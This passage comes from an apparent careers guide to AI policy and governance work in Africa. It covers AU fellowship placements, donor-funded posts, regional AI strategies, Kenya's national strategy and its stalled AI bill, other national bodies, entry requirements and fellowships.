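None of the twelve placements is in AI policy. Four fellows are full-stack developers, three analyse data, and the others work on business software, human resources systems, communications, business analysis and a coordination tool. enpact's *Open Fellowship Positions at the African Union* mentions AI in one role, where the fellow would add it to websites about Agenda 2063, the AU's long-term development plan. The placement closest to policy is in the unit that connects the Commission with AUDA-NEPAD, where the fellow's duties include research, policy briefs and looking after the coordination tool.

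For someone who wants to work on AI governance, the main benefit would be a year of seeing how the AU works and meeting its staff. The 2026 group is only the third since 2021, so there may not be a call for applications every year. Applications for 2026 closed on 1 March, interviews were held in mid-March, and the fellows started on 1 April, so candidates had to be ready to move within weeks.

### What donor money does to the jobs

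Member states cover only about a quarter of the AU's programme budget, so outside funders pay for many of the posts that a policy specialist might apply for. They do this in several ways:

- **A grant to the Commission.** The European Union funds the project behind the P2 early-warning post in the table above. In its notice, the African Union made renewal "subject to funding availability", as well as to performance.
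- **A consultancy.** In October 2024 the African Union's *Request for Expressions of Interest* sought a digital consultant to work with the Information Society Division on a project linked to the World Bank. The duties included contributing to reports for the Bank.
- **A secondment.** GIZ's *Senior Technical Advisor* is a job with the German agency, whose holder works at AUDA-NEPAD on soil health. The adviser's task is to help AUDA-NEPAD carry out a grant agreement.

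The funder and the AU decide in the grant what the project is for, and the people hired for it then deliver the agreed results and report on them. An AI specialist who cares most about testing models for safety might still spend the year on digital identity or farm data, if the grant is for those. When the grant ends, the post may end too, even if the AU still needs the work.

Donor funding is not the only reason for short contracts. The P3 education post supports the AU's own strategies and its notice names no donor, yet its contract runs for only eleven months at a time. Grants also pay for jobs that the AU could not otherwise afford. If the Commission hires a team to carry out the Strategy, it will probably do so through a donor project, because it can fill regular posts only as its approved funds allow. Before accepting a grant-funded post, a candidate should ask when the grant ends and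 who would pay afterwards.

### The regional communities and Smart Africa

The East African Science and Technology Commission, an institution of the East African Community (EAC), leads work on the EAC's draft AI strategy for 2026–2031. EAC Germany's *EAC in the Global AI Discourse* (2026), published on a website about EAC cooperation with Germany, says the strategy will focus on practical uses in farming, diagnosis, business and public services. These priorities are much like the AU's.

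Ministers from the region adopted a declaration on AI in Kigali on 1 April 2026 (Benamara, 2026). It recognises AI as a driver of economic transformation and regional integration. Experts from eight member states also reviewed the draft regional strategy at a two-day workshop in Kampala, according to New Vision. ITWeb's *East Africa validates regional AI strategy* describes the draft as validated and aligned with the Continental Strategy, but expert validation comes before adoption by governments. *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the draft was before ministers on 17 November 2026.

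This may be a good time to look for work at the East African Community (EAC). Its ministers approved a phased recruitment plan in 2026 to strengthen the community's institutions, according to an EAC press release. The announcement links the hiring to the EAC's general development strategy, so it does not guarantee any AI posts, but the science and technology commission will need staff to carry out its own plan.

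COMESA, a trade bloc of 21 states in eastern and southern Africa, works more directly with national governments. In July 2026 it began consultations on national AI strategies, starting with Kenya and Zambia. It aims to "harmonise policies, standards and regulations" across its members (Whitehead, 2026, *COMESA Launches National AI Strategy Consultations Across 21 Member States*). It is also developing frameworks to help members use AI safely (Waitathu, *Comesa member states moot harmonised AI framework*). This work suits a lawyer or policy analyst who can compare rules between countries, and it may affect national law sooner than a continental text would.

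Security work is another route into the regional bodies. Amani Africa reported that a technical workshop in Kigali in November 2025 adopted a joint roadmap for the AU and the regional communities to use AI in early warning of conflicts. The Strategy's drafting team included one staff member from ECOWAS and two from SADC, and officers in such posts would be natural contacts for an applicant.

Smart Africa is a separate alliance of governments, companies and development partners that promotes digital technology. Its board set up an Africa AI Council in November 2025, according to 35Nord's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a paid press release. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, chairs the board, which includes 42 heads of state and the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy. The commissioner's seat gives the AU a say in the alliance, but it also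 means Mataboge's department now has to track Smart Africa's council as well as the AU's own Working Group, Advisory Group and technology panel.

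## Posts in national governments and the ways into them

Most of the work the AU wants done on AI falls to national officials. The Strategy is not binding, and neither the Commission nor a regional community can pass a member state's laws or set its budget. National plans can also be large. Kenya's would cost 152 billion shillings, about $1.18 billion, according to The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*. That is more than the United Arab Emirates has promised for AI across the continent. The Kenyan government has yet to work out how to pay for all of it.

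### National strategies and draft laws

In 2024 the AU listed six national AI strategies. In March 2025 Kenya became the sixteenth African country to have one, according to *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030* by CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

Part of the increase probably comes from differences in what counts as an AI strategy. The *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) cites a 2021 UNESCO survey in which thirteen African governments already claimed to have launched one. It also counts South Africa as having a strategy, although South Africa has only a policy framework. In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (June 2026), the legal scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u put the number of states with some kind of AI policy at "over a dozen".

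AI laws are rarer. Yilma and Mutung'u report that Kenya and Ethiopia have tabled draft AI laws, while Morocco, Egypt and Nigeria are considering legislation. The Kenyan and Ethiopian drafts follow the European Union's approach, which bans the most dangerous uses of AI and sets duties for the others according to risk. Knowing the EU's AI Act is therefore useful for a lawyer, though Yilma and Mutung'u warn against copying rules written for countries with well-funded regulators.

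New laws may not change much while governments leave older ones unenforced. Many African states passed data protection laws without setting up a regulator, or set one up without enough money to do its job. The same could happen with AI laws, so a job-seeker should check whether a new office has a budget before counting on it to hire.

### The jobs in the AU's requests

Several of the AU's requests to member states would create work if governments acted on them. The AU wants independent institutions that enforce standards and give people a way to complain, as CIPIT's *An In-Depth Analysis of the AU -AI Continental Strategy* explains. It also wants "AI transparency registers" that list the systems in use, their risks and the groups they could harm. Other requests concern national AI councils, procurement standards and training for diplomats. Kenya has responded to each request, but mostly in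 documents rather than in practice.

| What the AU wants | Who would do the work | What Kenya had by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A national AI council | Policy staff who brief ministers and coordinate departments | A Cabinet committee on AI |
| An independent oversight body | Lawyers, investigators and technical auditors | A proposed AI commissioner, in a stalled bill |
| Procurement standards | Contract lawyers and technical specialists | A plan to write guidelines |
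| A public register of AI systems | Auditors and data staff | A proposed register of high-risk systems, in the same bill |
| Trained negotiators | Foreign ministry staff | A planned AI diplomacy programme |

Only the Cabinet committee clearly exists. Its members are ministers, so any jobs would be among the officials who support them.

### Kenya in detail

Kenya's ICT ministry published a national AI strategy in March 2025. Its three pillars are digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Governance is one of four supporting themes, along with talent, investment and ethics. The government wants Kenya to become Africa's leading hub for building AI models, which is more ambitious than most of what the AU proposes.

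Germany, the EU, Britain and a Canadian research agency supported the work, and the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network, led the town halls, focus groups and interviews. As at the AU, someone working for a donor-funded organisation could influence the text without holding a government post.

Kenya's government released the *Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap* at the end of 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation. About 26 of its more than 140 pages cover data centres, networks and network security, and five cover governance. In those five, the government concedes that its regulators work "independently without a unified approach".

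Safety is one of four parts of the governance chapter and takes up less than a page. The government plans to write local safety standards, check compliance through audits and set up a National AI Risk and Safety Institute. The chapter does not mention loss of human control or mass-casualty weapons. In the 2025 strategy, the government did name automated cyberattacks as a possible misuse of AI. However, it measures progress on safer AI by the fall in reported incidents such as data breaches and privacy violations, which would be little evidence of how advanced models behave.

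In November 2024 Kenya became the only African founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of governments that cooperate on testing advanced AI. It had no such institute of its own. It promised one in March 2025 and was still planning it in the roadmap nine months later. An official who represented Kenya in the network would have one of the few government jobs in Africa directly concerned with frontier AI safety, but would have few technical staff at home to call on.

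#### The stalled AI bill

Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator, proposed a much stronger system in February 2026. Her bill would create an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, with powers to inspect premises, demand information from companies and impose fines, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). The commissioner would sort AI systems into four risk levels and keep a public register of the high-risk ones. Anyone who deployed a high-risk system without the required risk assessment could face a fine of up to five million shillings, two years in prison, or both.

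The bill had its first reading on 2 April. It had not had a second by August, according to Mzalendo's parliamentary tracker entry, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026). In October the Senate's ICT committee rejected it, finding the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry, Ngugi reported in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (2026). Ngugi thinks the committee's concerns are reasonable, because many Kenyan AI companies are small start-ups without legal teams, but points out that the country still has no dedicated AI law.

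According to Whitehead's *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (2026), the committee wants the Senate to drop the bill and wait for a national AI policy. The government had planned the same order in both its strategy and its roadmap, with a national policy and voluntary standards first and an AI Act to follow as the technology matured. Nyamu's bill skipped those first steps. Unless the Senate overrules its committee, the next job openings in Kenya are therefore more likely to involve drafting policy in the ICT ministry than enforcing rules at a new regulator.

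#### Which offices do what

Kenya's State Department for ICT and the Digital Economy leads on policy. In July 2026 the Cabinet added a standing committee to drive the strategy and coordinate policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya's Cabinet forms AI committee, adopts outsourcing policy*). The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner enforces the 2019 Data Protection Act, which covers some automated decisions and is the closest Kenya has to an AI law. Parliament passes laws and approves spending, and the Public Service Commission recruits for much of the civil service.

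Security work is growing too. A government technical committee in Kenya has proposed a national framework against AI-enabled cyber threats, including deepfakes (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes*). Someone with a cybersecurity background may find this work an easier way into AI policy than waiting for the safety institute.

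### Nigeria, Rwanda, Ethiopia and South Africa

Nigeria already has a public body for AI, the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics. Nigeria's 2025 strategy includes grants for local innovators, computing infrastructure and early public-sector projects in health and agriculture, according to *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* (Williams, 2026). Much of the work there involves funding research and running projects.

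Rwanda gives its telecoms regulator a larger role. The Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority and the ICT ministry together produced the national AI policy, whose timetable runs to the 2027/28 financial year. According to Williams, the policy proposes a Responsible AI Office to coordinate public-sector pilots. CIPIT credits Rwanda's earlier data strategy, for 2017–2022, with giving the national statistics institute the means to improve public records and data sharing. That makes the institute a sensible place to look for AI work.

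Besides its draft law, Ethiopia has a state body, the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute. The institute is an obvious place for technical staff to work, and the prime minister's role as the AU's champion for AI may give it more influence.

South Africa lags in AI policy despite its large economy and strong universities. Its 2024 policy framework has priorities much like the AU's, but Williams describes the policy as still at the framework stage. This leaves room for people who can write and cost a policy, although a candidate looking for an established AI office would do better in Nigeria or Ethiopia.

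### What the jobs involve

A ministry policy officer drafts strategies, consults other departments and companies, and prepares advice for the minister. AI will often be one of several subjects the officer covers. The officer may spend one week on rules for public data and the next on a funding request for a computing centre. This post offers the most influence over a first national policy, because the officer has to turn general aims into duties, deadlines and costs.

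Regulators work on narrower questions and have more legal power. Staff at a data protection office investigate complaints and check whether an organisation had the right to use people's data in an automated decision. Telecoms regulators handle networks and licences, and Rwanda's has also helped write AI policy. Neither job depends on a new AI law, so both are safer choices than a post at a regulator that parliament has not yet approved.

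Parliamentary advisers explain bills to members, compare the bills with foreign laws and suggest amendments. Kenya's Senate published a detailed digest of Nyamu's bill, a good example of what such staff write. Their work is anonymous but can matter a great deal when few committee members know the subject.

At a national standards body, engineers and lawyers turn words such as "safe" and "fair" into tests that a product can pass or fail. Kenya plans conformity assessments and safety audits, so it will need people who can do this. Of the national posts, this work probably makes the most direct use of experience in testing models.

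A diplomat negotiates texts at the UN and defends positions that several ministries have agreed on. Kenya's strategy includes an AI diplomacy programme meant to make the country more active in setting international rules. The AU also treats the risks it calls "existential" as a matter for diplomacy, so an official may deal with frontier risks more in a foreign ministry than in an ICT ministry.

### Entry rules

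Nyamu's bill gives the clearest picture of what a government might ask of a senior AI official. The commissioner would need:

- a master's degree in AI, computer science, engineering, data science, law, ethics or a related field;
- ten years' experience in an area such as AI governance, data protection or technology policy;
- ten years' experience in managing institutions;
- to satisfy the constitution's rules on leadership and integrity.

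Those constitutional rules reserve state offices for Kenyan citizens and bar most dual nationals. A Kenyan who has taken a second citizenship abroad might therefore have to give it up to take office.

The Public Service Commission would advertise the post, interview candidates and send three names to the president, whose choice would need parliament's approval. The term would be five years, renewable once. The bill leaves qualifications for junior staff to later regulations. It would also reserve two seats on an advisory committee for experts in AI ethics and human rights and one for civil society. The committee would meet at least four times a year, so members could keep their main jobs.

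Kenya's internship schemes are a more realistic starting point for graduates. The government plans to add AI and data analytics specialisms to the Presidential Digital Talent Programme and the Public Service Internship Programme.

Recruitment differs by country. French-speaking states commonly fill permanent civil service posts through a competitive examination, the *concours*, which may take place only at certain times. Nigeria's constitution requires federal appointments to reflect the country's different states, so a candidate's state of origin can affect their chances. Foreigners will usually find it easier to work on national policy through a donor, a university or a consultancy.

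### Research groups and fellowships

Researchers can reach governments without joining the civil service, as Chinasa Okolo did with Nigeria's strategy. CIPIT, in Nairobi, does the same by publishing legal analysis of the Kenyan and continental strategies. The African Observatory on Responsible AI is closer to the AU, whose Strategy names it as the kind of institution the AU wants to support. Rachel Adams, who contributed to the Strategy, has led the observatory.

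Two short fellowships in 2026 were aimed at people who want to move into this field.

| | Policy Innovation Centre | Code for Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks, online, 6–8 hours a week | 3 months |
| Who could apply | Nigerians, and other Africans living on the continent | Mid-career professionals in 14 countries in and around the Sahel |
| Places | Not stated | 2 |
| Pay | None listed | $500 a month |
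| Main output | A policy project | Regulatory reports, workplace policies and impact assessments |
| Deadline | 10 April | 30 March |

For its *AI Ethics & Governance Fellowship 2026* (2026), the Policy Innovation Centre prefers applicants who already influence policy, deploy technology or research AI. The training fits around a job, and a ministry official could use the fellowship project to draft something their department needs.

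Code for Africa's *AI Ethics Fellowship* pays only $1,500 in total and expects applicants to have drafted or reviewed policy before. Its partners may be more useful to fellows than the stipend. One of them, the European Partnership for Democracy, works with the AU and ECOWAS on digital rights. The chair of the AU's Advisory Group sits on the board of another, the Kofi Annan Foundation.

Both fellowships focus on ethics, regulation and rights. Neither organiser mentions loss of control or dangerous capabilities in its call for applications. The ILINA Program, a Nairobi research group that trains African researchers to work on severe risks, is the main exception among these organisations. Its leader, Cecil Abungu, co-wrote the 2023 paper on what the Global South can contribute to governing highly capable AI. The programme suits someone set on frontier AI safety much better than either fellowship.

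There is little public evidence on where these programmes lead. The Policy Innovation Centre promises access to an alumni network, but neither it nor Code for Africa gives figures on the jobs alumni hold. Okolo's career shows that research can lead to government work, but she already had a strong academic record, so her career is weak evidence of what a twelve-week course can do. It would help applicants to ask for the names of two or three former fellows and find out what they do now.

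A newer group, the Africa Public Interest AI Council, may add a few advisory roles. According to Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, it launched in October 2026 and will advise governments on technology rules, public participation, local languages and data ownership. It also plans to cover AI's risks to democracy and inclusion. It is separate from Smart Africa's similarly named Africa AI Council.

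### Whether a national post has more influence

The case for working in a national government rests on its legal power and money. A minister can put AI into a budget, and a regulator can order a company to change what it does. An official at the AU Commission can write guidance but then has to persuade 55 governments to follow it. A Kenyan Senate committee may have decided the fate of an AI law with one recommendation, which no AU department could do.

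National officials also help write continental policy through the AU's Working Group on AI. A Kenyan or Nigerian official can bring a national position to Addis Ababa and then put the agreed text into effect at home. Commission staff can help write the text, but they can't put it into effect in a member state.

Small states have good reason to pool expertise. A government with three or four digital policy officials cannot draft a law, test AI products and attend every UN meeting. It also has little bargaining power with a foreign AI company. Yilma and Mutung'u describe regulators without resources, and CIPIT sees regional centres of excellence as a way to share knowledge and build skills. Even Kenya, which has a larger technology sector than most of its neighbours, wants to harmonise data, tax and cybersecurity laws across East Africa.

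Pooling work across governments helps most when the task is the same everywhere, such as testing an AI model in Swahili or writing a standard procurement clause. Each government still needs someone who can fit the result into its own law and defend the cost. A specialist in a country like Kenya or Nigeria will therefore usually have more influence in a national post, while one in Lesotho or Comoros might achieve more at a regional body whose model rules several governments could adopt.

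National influence is less secure, however. A committee rejected Nyamu's bill eight months after it was published. Kenya's ICT ministry also seems to have changed ministers while it was preparing the national strategy, since the acknowledgements thank the minister for "her support" but a man signed the foreword. The permanent officials had to continue the work under the new minister.
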